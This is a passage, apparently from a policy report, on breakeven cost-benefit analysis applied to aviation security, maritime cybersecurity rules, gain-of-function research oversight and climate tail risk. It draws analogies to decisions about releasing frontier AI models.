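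The historical average isn't necessarily a better guide than the insurers' model, because a single very large attack could multiply it, as happened in 2001. Insurers could go bankrupt by ignoring attacks that have never occurred, so their model includes them. But the probabilities of those attacks are expert judgments with almost no record to check them against. Using the model let LaTourrette and Willis solve for *r*, but they had to accept someone else's estimate of the threat. They acknowledged this and presented the results for different threat levels side by side.

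For comparison, they also did the calculation for a single scenario, the detonation of a nuclear device. The average loss across the model's 740 versions of this attack was $42 billion. At a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year, the rule would break even if it prevented one such detonation every 100 years. For the worst version, with a loss of $625 billion, it would break even if it prevented one about every 1,400 years.

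These numbers make the rule look worthwhile, but only because the analyst chose an enormous loss. A terrorist with a nuclear device might never pass through a land border crossing, or might have a valid passport. The calculation also leaves out smaller attacks that the rule might prevent. An analyst who wants a lenient breakeven point can nearly always get one by choosing a worse scenario, unless the analyst must also state how likely that scenario is and how much the rule would reduce the risk.

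LaTourrette and Willis thought single scenarios were best suited to rules aimed at one type of weapon or target. Their own model left out indirect economic losses, government buildings and employees, and injuries to people who were not at work, so it probably understated the benefits of the rule. The cost estimate, however, may have missed the harm to trade with Canada and Mexico.

### Attackers who change targets

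Farrow and Shapiro argued that the Department of Homeland Security's breakeven analyses depended on important assumptions that the department did not state. In the scanner rule, for example, TSA counted the whole loss from a prevented bombing as a benefit. This is right only if a bomber who cannot get onto a plane gives up, but bombers may instead attack a train station or the queue in front of the scanner.

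The formula can be adjusted for this. Suppose that a share *s* of the attackers whom a rule stops go on to attack something else, causing a loss *M*. Each attack prevented then saves *L* − *sM* instead of *L*, and the number of attacks that the rule must prevent each year becomes

*rf* = *C* / (*L* − *sM*)

The bomb on a 737-700 would cause a loss of $1.075 billion. If half of the thwarted bombers carried out another attack that cost $1 billion, each prevented bombing would save only $575 million. To break even, the scanners would have to prevent one bombing every 2.8 years instead of every 5.25. If all of the bombers switched to equally costly targets, the scanners would save nothing and could not break even at any level of threat, and if the bombers switched to worse targets, the rule would do harm.

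A commenter raised this objection to the scanner proposal. TSA answered that it could still protect aviation, which faced a high level of risk, even though other targets existed. That explains why a transport agency would want the scanners, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole would suffer fewer losses, which a regulatory impact analysis is supposed to establish.

Researchers disagree about how much terrorists would switch targets in response to protection. Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, argued that there is practically no limit to the number of targets and that terrorists are free to move from a protected one to an unprotected one of similar value. On this view, protecting particular places makes sense only in a limited number of cases. Lakdawalla, in *Homeland Security Regulation*, concluded that switching depends on the type of protection.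 Measures that make an attack on one building less likely to succeed may push it elsewhere, but those that save lives inside the building after an attack might not, if terrorists care more about spectacular damage to a famous target than about the exact number of deaths.

There is also evidence that many terrorists adapt poorly. Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart cite interviews and court records from Spain and the United Kingdom which suggest that Islamist militants there planned badly, made frequent mistakes and learned slowly. Someone who fails to build one kind of bomb may not have a second plan. So *s* is probably well below 1 for some groups, though nobody has a good estimate of it.

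LaTourrette and Willis avoid part of the problem by defining the reduction as the fall in losses from *all* attacks. If a rule moves an attack from a plane to a train, the total still includes the losses from that attack. But the analyst has to predict which targets attackers will switch to before judging whether a 10 percent reduction is plausible.

The same correction applies to a decision to withhold an AI model. A person who wanted to use the model to plan an attack may plan it with another model or without one, so withholding the model prevents only part of the harm. The concept of marginal risk already includes this correction.

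### Cockpit barriers and air marshals

Critics of security spending have also found breakeven analysis useful. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied it to three defences against hijackers crashing an airliner into a building, as in September 2001. The three were a light secondary barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit whenever a pilot opens the door in flight, the programme that lets pilots carry guns, and the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights.

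They first estimated how likely hijackers would be to fail without any of the three. They gave each of eleven defences on the ground, such as intelligence work and checkpoint screening, a 10 percent chance of stopping the plot. On board, they gave passengers 5 percent, cabin crew 10 percent, any law enforcement officers who happened to be travelling 1 percent, and the hardened cockpit door 75 percent. If these chances are independent, the hijackers get past everything with a probability of

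0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07

The existing defences therefore stop about 93 percent of plots. A secondary barrier that works 75 percent of the time raises this to about 98 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points. Air marshals fly on perhaps 5 percent of flights. Stewart and Mueller doubled this to 10 percent, in case the marshals choose the riskier flights, and assumed that marshals on board always stop the attack. Even with these assumptions, the marshals added less than 1 percentage point.

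They took $50 billion as a reasonable middle value for the loss. The 2001 attack on the Pentagon had cost around $10 billion, including the wider disruption, and each plane strike on the World Trade Center had cost up to $100 billion.

| Measure | Cost per year | Gain in plots stopped | Breakeven number of plots per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | 0.005 (one every 200 years) |
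| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | 0.02 (one every 50 years) |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 |

Stewart and Mueller concluded that barriers were good value and that air marshals were not. Even with both the loss and the marshals' effectiveness doubled, the marshals would break even only if there were more than one plot every two years. Stewart and Mueller proposed fitting barriers to every US airliner, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the marshals' budget by three quarters. By their figures, this would save about $865 million a year. Keeping all of the marshals while making the other two changes would stop only an extra 0.1 percent of plots.

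The last column of the table needs the same care as the critics' figure for body scanners. Stewart and Mueller call these attacks "otherwise successful", but the calculation works only if that means plots that would succeed with no defences in place. If it means plots that would get past all of the other defences, the barrier stops 75 percent of them and breaks even at one plot about every 2,800 years. The marshals stop 10 percent and break even at one plot every four years. That is much less absurd than 2.4 a year, but still hard to reconcile with a decade in which no such plot succeeded.

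Their ranking of the measures holds despite this problem. All three guard against the same attack, so the unknown threat and the uncertain loss affect each of them equally. A dollar spent on barriers prevents several hundred times as much expected loss as a dollar spent on marshals, regardless of the values of those two numbers. Someone who doesn't know how likely a hijacking is can still use this result to decide where to spend the next dollar, but not whether to spend it. A developer choosing between two safeguards against the same misuse of a model could make a similar comparison without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

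The comparison depends on the estimates of effectiveness, and Stewart and Mueller admit that data on these are scarce. Their independence assumption could also fail. Better screening, for instance, might keep guns off planes, making it easier for a marshal to overpower hijackers. Marshals can also move to a new threat at short notice, whereas a cockpit barrier protects only the cockpit. Accounting for these points might narrow the gap, but the adjustments would have to be very large to close it.

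Stewart and Mueller also defend the breakeven formula's use of average losses. They argue that government agencies normally work with averages because governments can absorb a large loss more easily than individuals can. That seems right for a $50 billion attack on a country as rich as the United States, but it is much less convincing for a loss that no government could absorb.

### Cybersecurity rules

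Regulators face many of the same difficulties with cyberattacks, because attackers also adapt. The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) set minimum requirements for US-flagged ships, offshore facilities and many ports. The rule, which took effect on 16 July 2025, requires a cybersecurity plan and a designated cybersecurity officer, among other things. The Coast Guard estimated that it would cost $138.7 million a year at a 2 percent discount rate, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025).

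At that cost, the rule would break even by preventing a $500 million incident every 3.6 years or a $5 billion one every 36 years. These losses are only illustrations, but they show that the breakeven rate depends heavily on whether the typical incident is a shipping company losing its booking system for a week or a major port shutting down for a month.

Counting prevented incidents also misses part of what the Coast Guard is trying to do, because the rule is meant to help operators respond to attacks and recover from them as well. Suppose that it prevents a share *r* of incidents and reduces the cost of the remaining ones by a share *q*. The expected loss then falls by

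*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*

If the rule prevents 10 percent of incidents and cuts the cost of the rest by 20 percent, the expected loss falls by 28 percent. The rule would then break even if cyberattacks on the ships and facilities it covers would otherwise cost about $495 million a year. An analyst who counted only the prevented incidents would put the breakeven point at almost $1.4 billion a year and might reject a worthwhile rule.

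Reporting requirements are even harder to analyse this way. In 2022, Congress directed the government to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Because a report comes too late to prevent the incident it describes, it mainly benefits other companies, which can protect themselves if the government warns them in time. To judge whether such a rule would break even, an analyst would need to know how often attackers reuse a method, how quickly the warnings go out and how many companies act on them.

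## Pandemic risk from research: permitting an activity with an unknown worst case

Some virologists make a virus more transmissible or more deadly to study how it might change in nature. They hope the results will help health agencies spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines and drugs. But the altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. People usually call this work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless biology.

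The decision to allow research that could cause a pandemic is probably the closest precedent for the decision to release a frontier model. The benefits are hard to measure, the worst outcome would be global, and most of the people at risk have no say. An agency that funds this research helps create the risk, unlike an agency that writes a security rule and imposes costs to stop somebody else's attack. The relevant test is therefore the one for the chemical plant, where the benefit *B* must be at least the added probability of disaster *p* times the loss *L*.

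### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It also encouraged researchers who already had funding to pause such experiments. Surveillance and vaccine development continued. About 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, seemed to involve such experiments.

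The government wanted to use the pause to write a policy, and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to make recommendations. NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and paid for a separate ethical analysis, according to the board's draft report (NSABB, 2016). Before Gryphon had finished, scientists on opposite sides of the debate published their own estimates.

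### Two estimates of one risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and argued that nobody should approve such experiments without a quantitative risk assessment. They offered a rough assessment for work on transmissible bird flu.

US records for the most dangerous agents showed four infections of laboratory workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. In models of influenza, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gives a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory causes a pandemic in a given year.

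For the loss, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. The upper figure is close to the death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu. They concluded that each laboratory-year of this work would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. (The article prints the smallest death toll from a pandemic as 2 million, but its inputs give about 17 million, which is also the figure needed to reach 2,000 expected deaths.)

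Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons its result could be too high or too low. Most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and a virus that spreads among animals might not spread among people. But some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States, and the calculation counts only deaths. The result also depends heavily on which records are used. A second set, from a federal institute's own laboratories, showed about one infection per 100 full-time years of work. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, that is about 10 percent a year, fifty times the rate in the first set.

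Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages ignored the precautions at his own facility. None of the infections in the US records involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one per 70,000 person-years, and then reduced it for each precaution:

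- Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs cut infections at least tenfold.
- Vaccination prevents 65 percent of the remaining infections.
- Antiviral drugs, given after any possible exposure, prevent 80 percent of what is left.

For a facility with ten workers, this comes to less than one infection in a million years. Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact instead of about a hundred, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond a worker less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

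| Per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure given | |

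Fouchier did not estimate expected deaths, and he thought the death tolls his opponents used were unrealistically high. But multiplying even the highest of them, about 1.6 billion, by his probabilities gives at most 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Most of the gap comes from the chance that an infection spreads. Reduced shedding and quarantine together account for a factor of 10,000, and nobody had measured the effect of either in a laboratory accident. Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figures existed for the individual safety measures and described his own estimates as conservative.

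The US records he cited are weaker evidence than they look. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, pointed out that a record of no infections in *n* laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to about 3/*n*. If the true rate were 3 in 2,044, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The absence of virus infections therefore lowers the upper limit only to about 0.15 percent a year, hardly different from the 0.2 percent they had used. They added that accidents had occurred at high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories commonly fail to report infections.

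Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but several depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, those workers would get neither the drug nor quarantine, and the chance of an escape would be about fifty times Fouchier's figure even if the vaccine still cut shedding a hundredfold. That is still only about one escape in 650 million years, but no laboratory's safety record could support a rate anywhere near that low.

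The two estimates also describe different laboratories, so both could be partly right. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, while Fouchier described his own, which was unusually careful, and concluded that research should resume only in places with comparable precautions. His critics had also asked for people with no personal stake to direct the risk assessment. A scientist assessing his own laboratory cannot meet that condition, and neither can an AI developer assessing its own safeguards.

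### What a year of research would have to be worth

Either estimate gives a breakeven benefit, *B* = *pL*, because expected deaths are already a probability multiplied by a loss. At $10 million per statistical life, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 2,000 expected deaths means that a single laboratory would have to produce benefits worth $20 billion a year to break even. Their higher figure would require $14 trillion a year, and Fouchier's probabilities would require at most about $500,000 a year.

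The 2016 budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds much of this research in the United States, was $4.7 billion. A project worth $50 million a year would easily pass the test on one side's numbers and fail it by a factor of 400 on the other side's most lenient numbers. The value of a statistical life is a poor guide to losses on this scale, but replacing it would not settle the dispute, because it multiplies both sides' figures equally.

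Even someone who finds Fouchier's argument convincing should use a breakeven benefit well above $500,000. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly wrong and the lower figure of 2,000 deaths is right. That possibility alone adds two expected deaths per laboratory-year, or $20 million, which is forty times the maximum from his calculation. A calculation with half a dozen assumed factors could easily have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, so the breakeven benefit can't sensibly be much below $20 million.

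Doubt affects the higher estimate much less. If there is an even chance that the true risk is zero rather than what Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate, the breakeven benefit falls only by half, to $10 billion. Averaging two estimates this far apart gives an answer close to the larger one unless the analyst is almost certain that it is wrong. This is a good reason for caution, but it also means that anyone who puts forward an alarming number can largely determine the result, so the larger estimate needs especially careful checking.

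The calculation becomes easier to judge if the benefit is also measured in pandemics. Fouchier noted that natural influenza pandemics have happened about every 30 years. If a natural pandemic and an escaped virus would kill the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the research breaks even when it reduces deaths from natural pandemics by a share of

30 × *p*

Given Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities, a laboratory-year of research would have to prevent between 0.3 and about 3 percent of one year's expected deaths from natural pandemics to break even. If the results stayed useful for 30 years, the lower figure would require a 0.01 percent reduction in each year's expected deaths. An influenza expert can at least argue about whether that is realistic without knowing how many people a pandemic would kill or what their lives are worth in dollars. If the escaped virus were ten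 times as deadly as a natural one, the required share would be ten times as large.

As with the chemical plant, only the benefit that safer work could not provide counts towards *B*. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the alternative to risky experiments is to spend the same money on other influenza research, vaccines or surveillance. Safer research could also lead to the unforeseeable discoveries that supporters of the experiments mention. Supporters also hoped the experiments would help identify dangerous strains in nature, but nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began.

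### Risk relative to a baseline

Gryphon's assessment did not settle the argument over absolute numbers. NIH had asked the firm for the absolute risk of a laboratory accident, but two of its analysts later explained that missing data had forced them to give a relative one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, reported that human error was the main source of risk. They found only one source that measured error rates in biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The United States also had no comprehensive system for recording accidents and near misses, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories there were.

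Gryphon therefore compared altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. Let *i* be the yearly chance that a worker is infected, *e* the chance that the infection escapes local control, and *D* the number of deaths if it does. The expected number of deaths is *ieD*. If an altered virus changes *e* to *e*′ and *D* to *D*′ but is no more likely to infect workers, its risk relative to the original is

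(*e*′ / *e*) × (*D*′ / *D*)

The poorly known infection rate *i* cancels out in a relative assessment of risk. Casagrande (2016) presented *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* to a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences and explained that the relative assessment had "cancelled out" much of the uncertainty. In one example, a change that made escape two or three times as likely and caused ten times as many deaths increased the risk by a factor of 20 to 30.

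As with Stewart and Mueller's ranking of defences against hijackers, the result cannot show whether the activity is worthwhile. If the original virus causes 0.0001 expected deaths per laboratory-year, a thirtyfold increase brings the total to 0.003, valued at $30,000. If it causes 100, the same increase brings the total to 3,000, valued at $30 billion. Casagrande likewise said that relative risk could show whether a laboratory needed more safeguards, but not whether the risks were worth the benefits.

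How risky an experiment looked also depended on which virus it was compared with. Gryphon's summaries had used the 1918 influenza virus as a rough "maximum allowable risk", partly because few people were then proposing to stop research on it. But exposure to a related virus had since given many people some protection against it, and when the analysts accounted for this, another historical strain came out as more dangerous. Casagrande called any choice of baseline arbitrary and wanted the government to set a maximum tolerable risk for each level of containment. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that without such a limit, disagreement over the acceptable baseline distracted people from the policy questions.

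The breakeven formula uses marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the probability of catastrophe. This is easy to confuse with relative risk, the ratio of the probabilities with and without the model. A model that raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 11 percent has a marginal risk ten million times that of a model that doubles a one in a billion chance, even though its relative risk is lower.

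Gryphon did solve for an unknown when it compared accidents with deliberate acts. It could not estimate how often somebody would steal a virus or contaminated equipment and secretly infect a member of the public, so it calculated how often this would have to happen to be as dangerous as laboratory accidents, given the historical rate of accidental infections. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. The frequency is this low because members of the public, unlike laboratory workers, have no health monitoring or isolation plan, so each infection would be much more likely to spread. Judging by past incidents, Casagrande thought this frequency plausible enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety. The breakeven method helped to set priorities even though neither risk had an agreed absolute value.

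Gryphon did not put numbers on the benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), a progress report to the advisory board, described the benefit assessment as largely qualitative. Gryphon compared what each kind of study might contribute with what other research could, and examined the obstacles between a laboratory finding and a useful vaccine or drug. Estimating the probability of getting past each obstacle would have meant predicting the course of science. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but that experts still did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments.

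The assessment gave a ratio for the risk but only a description of the benefit, so a breakeven calculation cannot combine them. The Food and Drug Administration could do such a calculation for its 2015 food safety rule because it at least knew what the rule would cost.

Gryphon lacked some numbers only because nobody had collected them. After an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974, investigators learned that another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, and the Federal Aviation Administration set up a no-fault system for reporting mistakes. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a similar system for laboratories, because near misses are far more common than escapes and can be used to measure how often each safeguard fails. They suggested spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and tracking. If a laboratory-year causes 2,000 expected deaths, this spending would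 break even by reducing the risk at one laboratory by 1 part in 4,000. On Fouchier's numbers, it would have to eliminate the risk at ten laboratories or more to break even. One reason to collect the data is to find out which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Reviews, conditions and more pauses

The White House finished the policy process in January 2017 without an agreed estimate of the risk. It recommended that each department review proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own framework that year, and the funding pause ended in December. Under the framework, reviewers consider a project's risks and benefits and whether the researchers can do the work safely. If the researchers cannot reduce the risks enough, the department can refuse to fund the project.

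Case-by-case review suits a risk that depends heavily on the laboratory. Reviewers can require precautions like those Fouchier described without deciding whether they reduce the risk a thousandfold or a billionfold. But they still have to decide how much risk justifies refusing a project, and outsiders can't easily tell how they do it. GAO found that HHS does not always share important information about these reviews with the public. GAO had also recommended that a single federal body evaluate the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, but nobody had arranged this by December 2025.

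In 2024, the government combined its rules for these pathogens with its rules for other research open to misuse. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. NIH suspended funding for the research that June. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy about pandemics because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

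The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible. If it is unclear whether a project meets this definition, the researchers and their institution must assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it outside the banned category. An independent review body then advises the funding agency.

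Neither the ban nor the review includes a numerical threshold. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. This likelihood covers what the experiment might produce, but not whether the product might escape. AI developers' capability thresholds for biology similarly depend on what a model can do. Such a rule avoids the 40-million-fold disagreement over escapes, but it treats Fouchier's laboratory the same as a careless one.

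The policy still involves weighing risks against benefits. A footnote to the definition of banned research calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm but gives no method, so two reviewers could classify the same project differently. Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported.

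Microbiologists object that the ban is itself a risk. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology called for investment in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" that could help detect and treat disease. If the research would have made a natural pandemic less deadly, the lives lost by stopping it belong in *B*.

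The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to send guidance to research institutions. A pause makes sense when the government can learn something during it that would change the decision. But the first pause lasted three years and ended without the accident data that Gryphon needed, and Ritterson and Casagrande noted that the 2017 White House guidance did not address the gap. Similarly, a developer that delays a model reduces uncertainty only if somebody uses the time to run tests that could change the release decision.

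The US government has controlled this research mainly through its funding. It acknowledges in the 2026 policy that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a government could not block a model's release by withholding grants.

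## Climate change: expected damage when the worst outcomes dominate

The highest death toll anyone used in the dispute over bird flu research was about 1.6 billion. That figure was very uncertain, but an analyst could put that single number into the formula as the loss *L*. Climate economists have had to ask what happens when no such number exists, because for every terrible outcome there is a worse one that is only somewhat less likely.

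### When the average loss depends on the cut-off

The breakeven probability *p* = *B*/*L* uses the average loss, *L*. Suppose an accident at the chemical plant would cost at least $1 billion, and the chance of it costing more than $*x* billion is *x*^(−*α*). This is a power law, the standard example of a fat tail, and a smaller *α* makes the tail fatter. If *α* is 2, one accident in 10,000 costs more than $100 billion, compared with one in ten if *α* is ½.

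An analyst might leave out accidents that cost more than *M* billion dollars because they seem too unlikely to consider. The average loss in billions of dollars is then 2(1 − 1/*M*) if *α* is 2, ln *M* if *α* is 1, and √*M* − 1 if *α* is ½. The last column of the table gives the breakeven probability of an accident for a plant worth $500 million.

| Largest loss counted | Average loss, *α* = 2 | Average loss, *α* = 1 | Average loss, *α* = ½ | Breakeven probability, *α* = ½ |
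|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.98 billion | $4.6 billion | $9 billion | 5.6% |
| $10 trillion | $2.00 billion | $9.2 billion | $99 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 quadrillion | $2.00 billion | $13.8 billion | $999 billion | 0.05% |

The cut-off hardly matters when *α* is 2, but when *α* is ½, raising it a hundredfold makes the average loss about ten times larger and reduces the breakeven probability to a tenth. The analyst can then get almost any answer by choosing the cut-off. Data on past accidents would not help much either, because the average loss across a hundred accidents would typically be about ten times the average across ten.

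William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines a planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might mean keeping buildings 100 metres away. The planner then considers rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the recommended distance changes a lot but eventually settles, the problem has weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the problem has strong tail dominance, and no best distance exists.

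Even weak tail dominance can matter a lot. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributed around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. He pointed out that people routinely insure against events that are at least as unlikely, such as car crashes.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a case of strong tail dominance. He started from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put this at probably between 2 and 4.5 °C, but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged across 22 studies and estimated about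 a 5 percent chance that it is more than 7 °C and about a 1 percent chance that it is more than 10 °C.

He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gas, for example from thawing permafrost. Without any feedback, a doubling would cause about 1.2 °C of warming. With feedback of strength *g*, it causes

1.2 / (1 − *g*)

A sensitivity of 7 °C corresponds to a *g* of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 to *g* for the extra gas raises the warming to 11.5 °C, and the same addition raises 10 °C to almost 23 °C. When *g* is close to 1, a small uncertainty about it produces a huge uncertainty about temperature. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, over about two centuries. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his theorem does not depend on them.

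The theorem concerns how much people can learn from limited evidence. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known centre. If its spread is also known, extreme outcomes are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. But people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and it could be larger than those observations suggest. Averaging over all possible spreads gives a Student's *t* curve, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number makes them as thin as the bell curve's.

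Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. If *C* is consumption, the value of an extra unit, or marginal utility, is

*C*^(−*η*)

where *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* at 2, someone whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much, and someone left with a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. Towards the bad end of the curve, marginal utility therefore grows exponentially while probability shrinks only as a power. Multiplying the two and adding up over all outcomes gives infinity. Taken literally, no sacrifice today would be too large to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

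### How much depends on the cap

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He put a floor under consumption and tied it to a parameter, *V*, which is like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. *V* is the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. At a *V* of 100, society would give up about 1 percent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction. Under the dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite for any given *V* but grows without limit as *V* increases.

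Weitzman thought that studies of what individuals pay for safety would support a *V* of about 100, and that the right figure for civilisation was presumably much higher. In one example he set *V* at 1,000 and *η* at 2, and found that society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of destruction. If *w* is the share of consumption that society would give up to remove a probability *q*, his utility function implies that

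*w* / (1 − *w*) = *qV*

The same equation gives the breakeven probability for a sacrifice of any size.

| *V* | Consumption given up to remove a 0.5% chance | Breakeven probability for giving up 1% of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1 in 990,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right. When critics proposed capping the loss, Weitzman replied that a cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap. The table supports him. This dependence is a particular problem for breakeven analysis, which is supposed to spare the analyst from estimating a probability, because the breakeven probability here is only as reliable as a guess about the value of civilisation.

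The theorem would also apply to about half a dozen other dangers that Weitzman listed, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was more worrying than the rest, though he admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He had a better reason in the case of asteroids, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a very large impact within two centuries at roughly a ten-thousandth of his 1 percent for a climate cataclysm. The theorem matters most where people have few observations and no theory that sets an upper limit on the damage.

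### What Nordhaus and Pindyck disputed

Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought the assumptions were very strong. The result requires marginal utility to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

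He also objected to basing the temperature estimates on an average of the upper limits from 22 studies, because this gives a study with very little data the same weight as one with a great deal, and combining the evidence would usually give a narrower range. He derived an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 °C from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice core data. Scientists have since narrowed the range further, and in 2021 the IPCC put the sensitivity between 2 and 5 °C with 90 percent confidence. Weitzman's adjustment for permafrost and similar feedbacks gives about 7 °C when it starts from 5 °C, compared with 11.5 °C when it starts from 7 °C.

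Weitzman had already replied that even if physics ruled out warming beyond some point, nobody would know how much damage the warming below that point could do. Most economic models took a damage curve fitted to 2 or 3 °C of warming and extended it to temperatures no human society has experienced.

To get around this, Nordhaus looked at past economic disasters. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person had fallen by more than half in about 1 percent of ten-year periods. He fitted power laws to various sets of disasters and got exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, with the worst disasters giving the lower values. Taking an exponent of 3 as an example, he calculated that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if *η* were at least 4, which he thought was more risk aversion than people normally show.

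That calculation seems to be off by one. If the chance of consumption falling below *C* shrinks like *C*³, the average of *C*^(−*η*) is infinite when *η* is 3. For the worst disasters, an *η* of about 2.3 would be enough to make it infinite. Economists commonly use values from 1.5 to 4, so the historical record is less reassuring than Nordhaus's draft suggests. The disasters in that record were also national, so other countries could still trade and send aid.

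His most useful point for a breakeven calculation is that the theorem does not include any policy choice. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be equally likely under every option and would cancel out of the comparison, however much damage they did. The calculation therefore needs to include only the part of the tail that the decision changes.

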